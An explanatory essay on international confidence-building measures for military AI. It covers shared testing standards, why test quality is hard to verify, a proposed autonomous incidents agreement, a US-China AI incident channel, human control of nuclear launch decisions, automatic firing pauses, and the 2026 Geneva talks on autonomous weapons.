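Two countries with automated guns on the same border may distrust each other completely, but neither wants a coding error to start a war. That shared interest makes confidence-building measures possible. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) defines these as steps that states take, alone or together, to build trust and prevent inadvertent conflict. They usually involve sharing information, giving notice of activities or allowing some monitoring. The United States and the Soviet Union used such measures for much of the Cold War while remaining enemies.

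### Shared testing standards

The US State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. States that endorse it say they will rigorously test military AI for well-defined uses throughout its life, and will be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. If a system keeps learning in service, they are to check that its safety features have not degraded. An American weapon programme that follows directive 3000.09 already does most of this.

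A shared standard could reduce the pressure to rush testing, as well as make accidental escalation less likely. CNAS warns that countries may cut tests short for fear that rivals will field their AI first, and that each country's haste then confirms the other's fear. But the Declaration is not legally binding and has no provision for inspections, so a country's endorsement does little to reassure its rivals.

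Horowitz counts sixty endorsers of the Declaration. Neither China nor Russia had joined by the end of 2024, so it mainly coordinates countries that were already unlikely to fight each other. It is unclear how much weight the Trump administration gives it. In February 2026, at a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of principles, but the United States and China did not. The United States had endorsed the text of the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024. Its decision not to sign in Spain suggests less interest in such agreements, though it did not withdraw the United States from the Declaration.

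### Why good tests are hard to prove

Suppose country A wants to convince country B that its AI-controlled border guns rarely fire by mistake. The most convincing evidence would be the full test report. But if the report shows that the guns miss half of all drones in fog, B's planners will schedule drone attacks for foggy weather. If A removes the fog results, B can't tell whether A tested in fog at all. Handing over the AI model would be worse, because B's engineers could search it for inputs that produce errors.

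A state's software can also change after its rival has inspected it. Inspectors under Cold War nuclear treaties could count missile silos, and a new silo takes months to build in full view of satellites. A technician can load a different AI model into a gun a few minutes after the inspectors leave, and the gun will look the same.

There are partial technical answers:

| What A could do | What B would learn | What B still could not check |
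|---|---|---|
| Describe its procedures, such as who approves a gun and after how many trials | How A says it tests | Whether A follows the procedures |
| Publish hashes of the model and the test report now, and release the files after an accident | That A has not rewritten the files since | Whether the gun was running that model |
| Supply a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that a secret model earned a certain score | The score on an agreed test, without the model's weights | Whether the test resembles the border |
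| Fit a tamper-resistant chip that reports the hash of the software in use | Which version the gun is running | Whether A has tampered with a chip in its own possession |
| Bring a gun to a neutral range and fly aircraft past it | How that gun behaves in those trials | Whether the guns on the border have the same software |

A could combine the zero-knowledge proof with the chip, so that B would know the score and know that the gun was running the model that got that score. But the proofs take far more computing than running the model, and B would have to trust hardware that A's soldiers guard. The hashes take much less computing, but they help only after an accident, and only if A agrees to release the files.

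Even a successful demonstration of how a system behaves can show a rival how to exploit it. If one state proves that its guns never fire at anything transmitting an airliner's signal, a rival can make an attack drone transmit that signal. States may therefore find it easier to agree on conduct that both sides can observe without examining each other's systems.

### An agreement on autonomous incidents

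American and Soviet warships regularly harassed each other in the 1960s, and some collided. Under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, both navies promised to keep clear of each other's ships, to stop simulating attacks by aiming weapons at them, and to give notice of dangerous activities. Officers met every year to review the incidents. The agreement did not limit either fleet or require either navy to explain how its weapons worked.

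Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement on the same model, as a forum for militaries to share information about deploying systems that use machine learning. It could build on existing talks between the United States and China about maritime incidents. The two sides could add navigation rules, such as requiring uncrewed vessels to stay at least 2 km from any ship with people aboard, and both could check compliance by radar.

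Rules such as a minimum distance for drones would help with accidental escalation, and with inadvertent escalation when one side misreads a drone's approach. CNAS points out that human crews can follow a broad order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". A drone follows its program even when the result makes no sense, but engineers can at least program and test a minimum distance.

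But a government could order a drone to harass a ship and then blame the software. The agreement would work better if it held the drone's owner responsible whether the act was ordered or the software failed. China has another reason to be reluctant. Its officials have long objected that safety rules for encounters near its coast make it easier for American forces to operate there.

### A hotline for AI incidents

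At their September 2026 meeting in Washington, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", in the Chinese foreign ministry's words. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that the White House described the outcome similarly but called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

If an air-defence battery shoots down a patrol aircraft by mistake, a call within minutes could reach the other side's leaders before they retaliate. The caller doesn't have to reveal any software. But the other side may not believe the shootdown was a mistake, so the caller also needs to offer something visible, such as switching off the radars of neighbouring batteries.

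The channel's value depends on details that the two governments had not made public by mid-November. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether the text defines an "incident" and who sits at each end. The second question matters a great deal for weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng worked on the dialogue and on notifying each other of threats, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, but both mainly handle economic policy and would not know why a battery had fired. The channel also helps only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

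The governments also agreed on regular talks about AI. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the first had taken place during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether their governments count that as the exchange, and neither seems to have announced a separate session. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication about AI's safety risks, but does not mention the incident channel. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

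Before Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That would be a modest start on shared testing standards, though it would cover commercial models, not weapons.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make because neither government wanted to give that decision to a machine. Horowitz treats the agreement as evidence that even these two rivals share an interest in avoiding inadvertent war.

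The promise is also narrow. A president who ordered a launch because warning software had wrongly reported an attack would not have broken it. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France made a broader commitment to keep humans involved in actions critical to informing and carrying out the decision. That would cover at least some warning systems.

Outsiders can't easily check either promise. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter. By most accounts, Horowitz writes, it would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff. Researchers still disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. If they can't settle that decades later, a rival's intelligence service is unlikely to know exactly what today's software does between a warning and a launch. A state that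 fears losing its leaders in a first strike also has a reason to keep such a system and not to describe it.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced a much wider understanding. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of it from the same interview. The first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the second that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first might rule out a drone that picks its own targets, unless launching the drone counts as human involvement. The second would allow the drone, because a strike on a single truck is hardly a major operation.

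VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Xinhua reports only that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, a general aim that many governments share. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations unless the limits are clear. For now, American and Chinese officers could interpret the agreement differently and still comply with it.

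### Leaving nuclear command alone

States could also promise not to hack, jam or poison AI that the other side uses for nuclear warning and command. This would address the danger that leaders who discover an intruder during a crisis will use their missiles while they still can. As a partial precedent, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to tell each other immediately about signs of interference with their missile-warning systems if the interference could create a risk of nuclear war.

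It is hard to decide what the promise should cover. If B uses one image model to find both conventional and nuclear launchers, it can protect the model only by admitting that its nuclear forces depend on the model, and A would then know where to look. If B instead declared half of its military computers off limits, A would refuse. B could avoid the problem by running separate models for its nuclear forces, but that costs more.

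Nobody can verify that an opponent has no hidden access, so a state might refuse to give up its own. Even without an agreement, staying out of nuclear networks may be worthwhile, because the discovery of an intrusion could cause panic.

The United States, China and Russia now have an opening to discuss this. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, their leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable, and President Putin said their declaration would not force anyone to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

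### Automatic pauses

Rival states could agree to an automatic pause like the trading halt that helped end the 2010 flash crash. Both sides would program their border guns to stop after a short exchange of fire and wait for a crew to approve each further shot.

In the earlier example, every shot provokes 1.2 more on average and each response takes ten seconds, so the guns would fire about 48 shots in two minutes. If they all paused after three rounds of responses, they would fire about five in total.

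Neither side can check beforehand that the other's software includes the pause, though both would notice afterwards if the guns had kept firing. Each might also fear that an enemy would open a real attack with a few shots meant to trigger the pause. That is a reason for the pause to require human approval for further fire instead of stopping the guns entirely, and to exempt missile defences. An army could also adopt a pause on its own, because if the other side's guns fire only in reply, the exchange ends once one side stops.

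### The UN talks in Geneva

All these measures leave states free to build autonomous weapons, but supporters of a treaty want binding limits on the weapons themselves. They and the other parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a week of talks in Geneva on 21 November 2026 by agreeing to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The accord may not be binding, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on a binding one to begin in 2026.

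About 100 countries supported binding rules on autonomous weapons, and seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed opening negotiations. The Red Cross, which also wants a treaty, argues that these weapons can be unpredictable in a way that a bullet is not, and that people must keep control of the use of force.

Russia, which led the opposition, has argued for years that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report, diplomats said Russia's procedural objections had caused some formal sessions to be cancelled. The United States also opposed committing to binding rules, and Trump has said he rejects "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. But diplomats told the Guardian that the American delegates, unlike the Russians, had looked for wording everyone could accept.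 Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays the Guardian's story, adds that Britain, France and Germany were among those preferring a non-binding agreement.

The same account lists China among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one. But in a 2022 proposal to the UN, China described unacceptable autonomous weapons as ones that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban based on that definition would affect almost nothing now in development.

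The convention decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a text. If each independently had a 99% chance of accepting a draft, the draft would still fail 72% of the time. In practice countries influence one another, and a vague enough text can satisfy them all, which is roughly what happened in Geneva.

States have a reasonable case for waiting to agree on rules for military AI. CNAS notes that governments around 1900 foresaw some of the dangers of air attack and poison gas, but their rules often did not fit the weapons that followed, and restraint frequently collapsed in wartime. Rules on AI could become outdated even faster. But an army that has built its defences around autonomous weapons by 2028 will be much harder to persuade to accept limits than one that is still testing them.

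Treaty supporters could instead negotiate outside the convention, as states did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. They would probably get stronger rules that way. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the cluster munitions treaty, and both Russia and Ukraine have used those weapons in their war.
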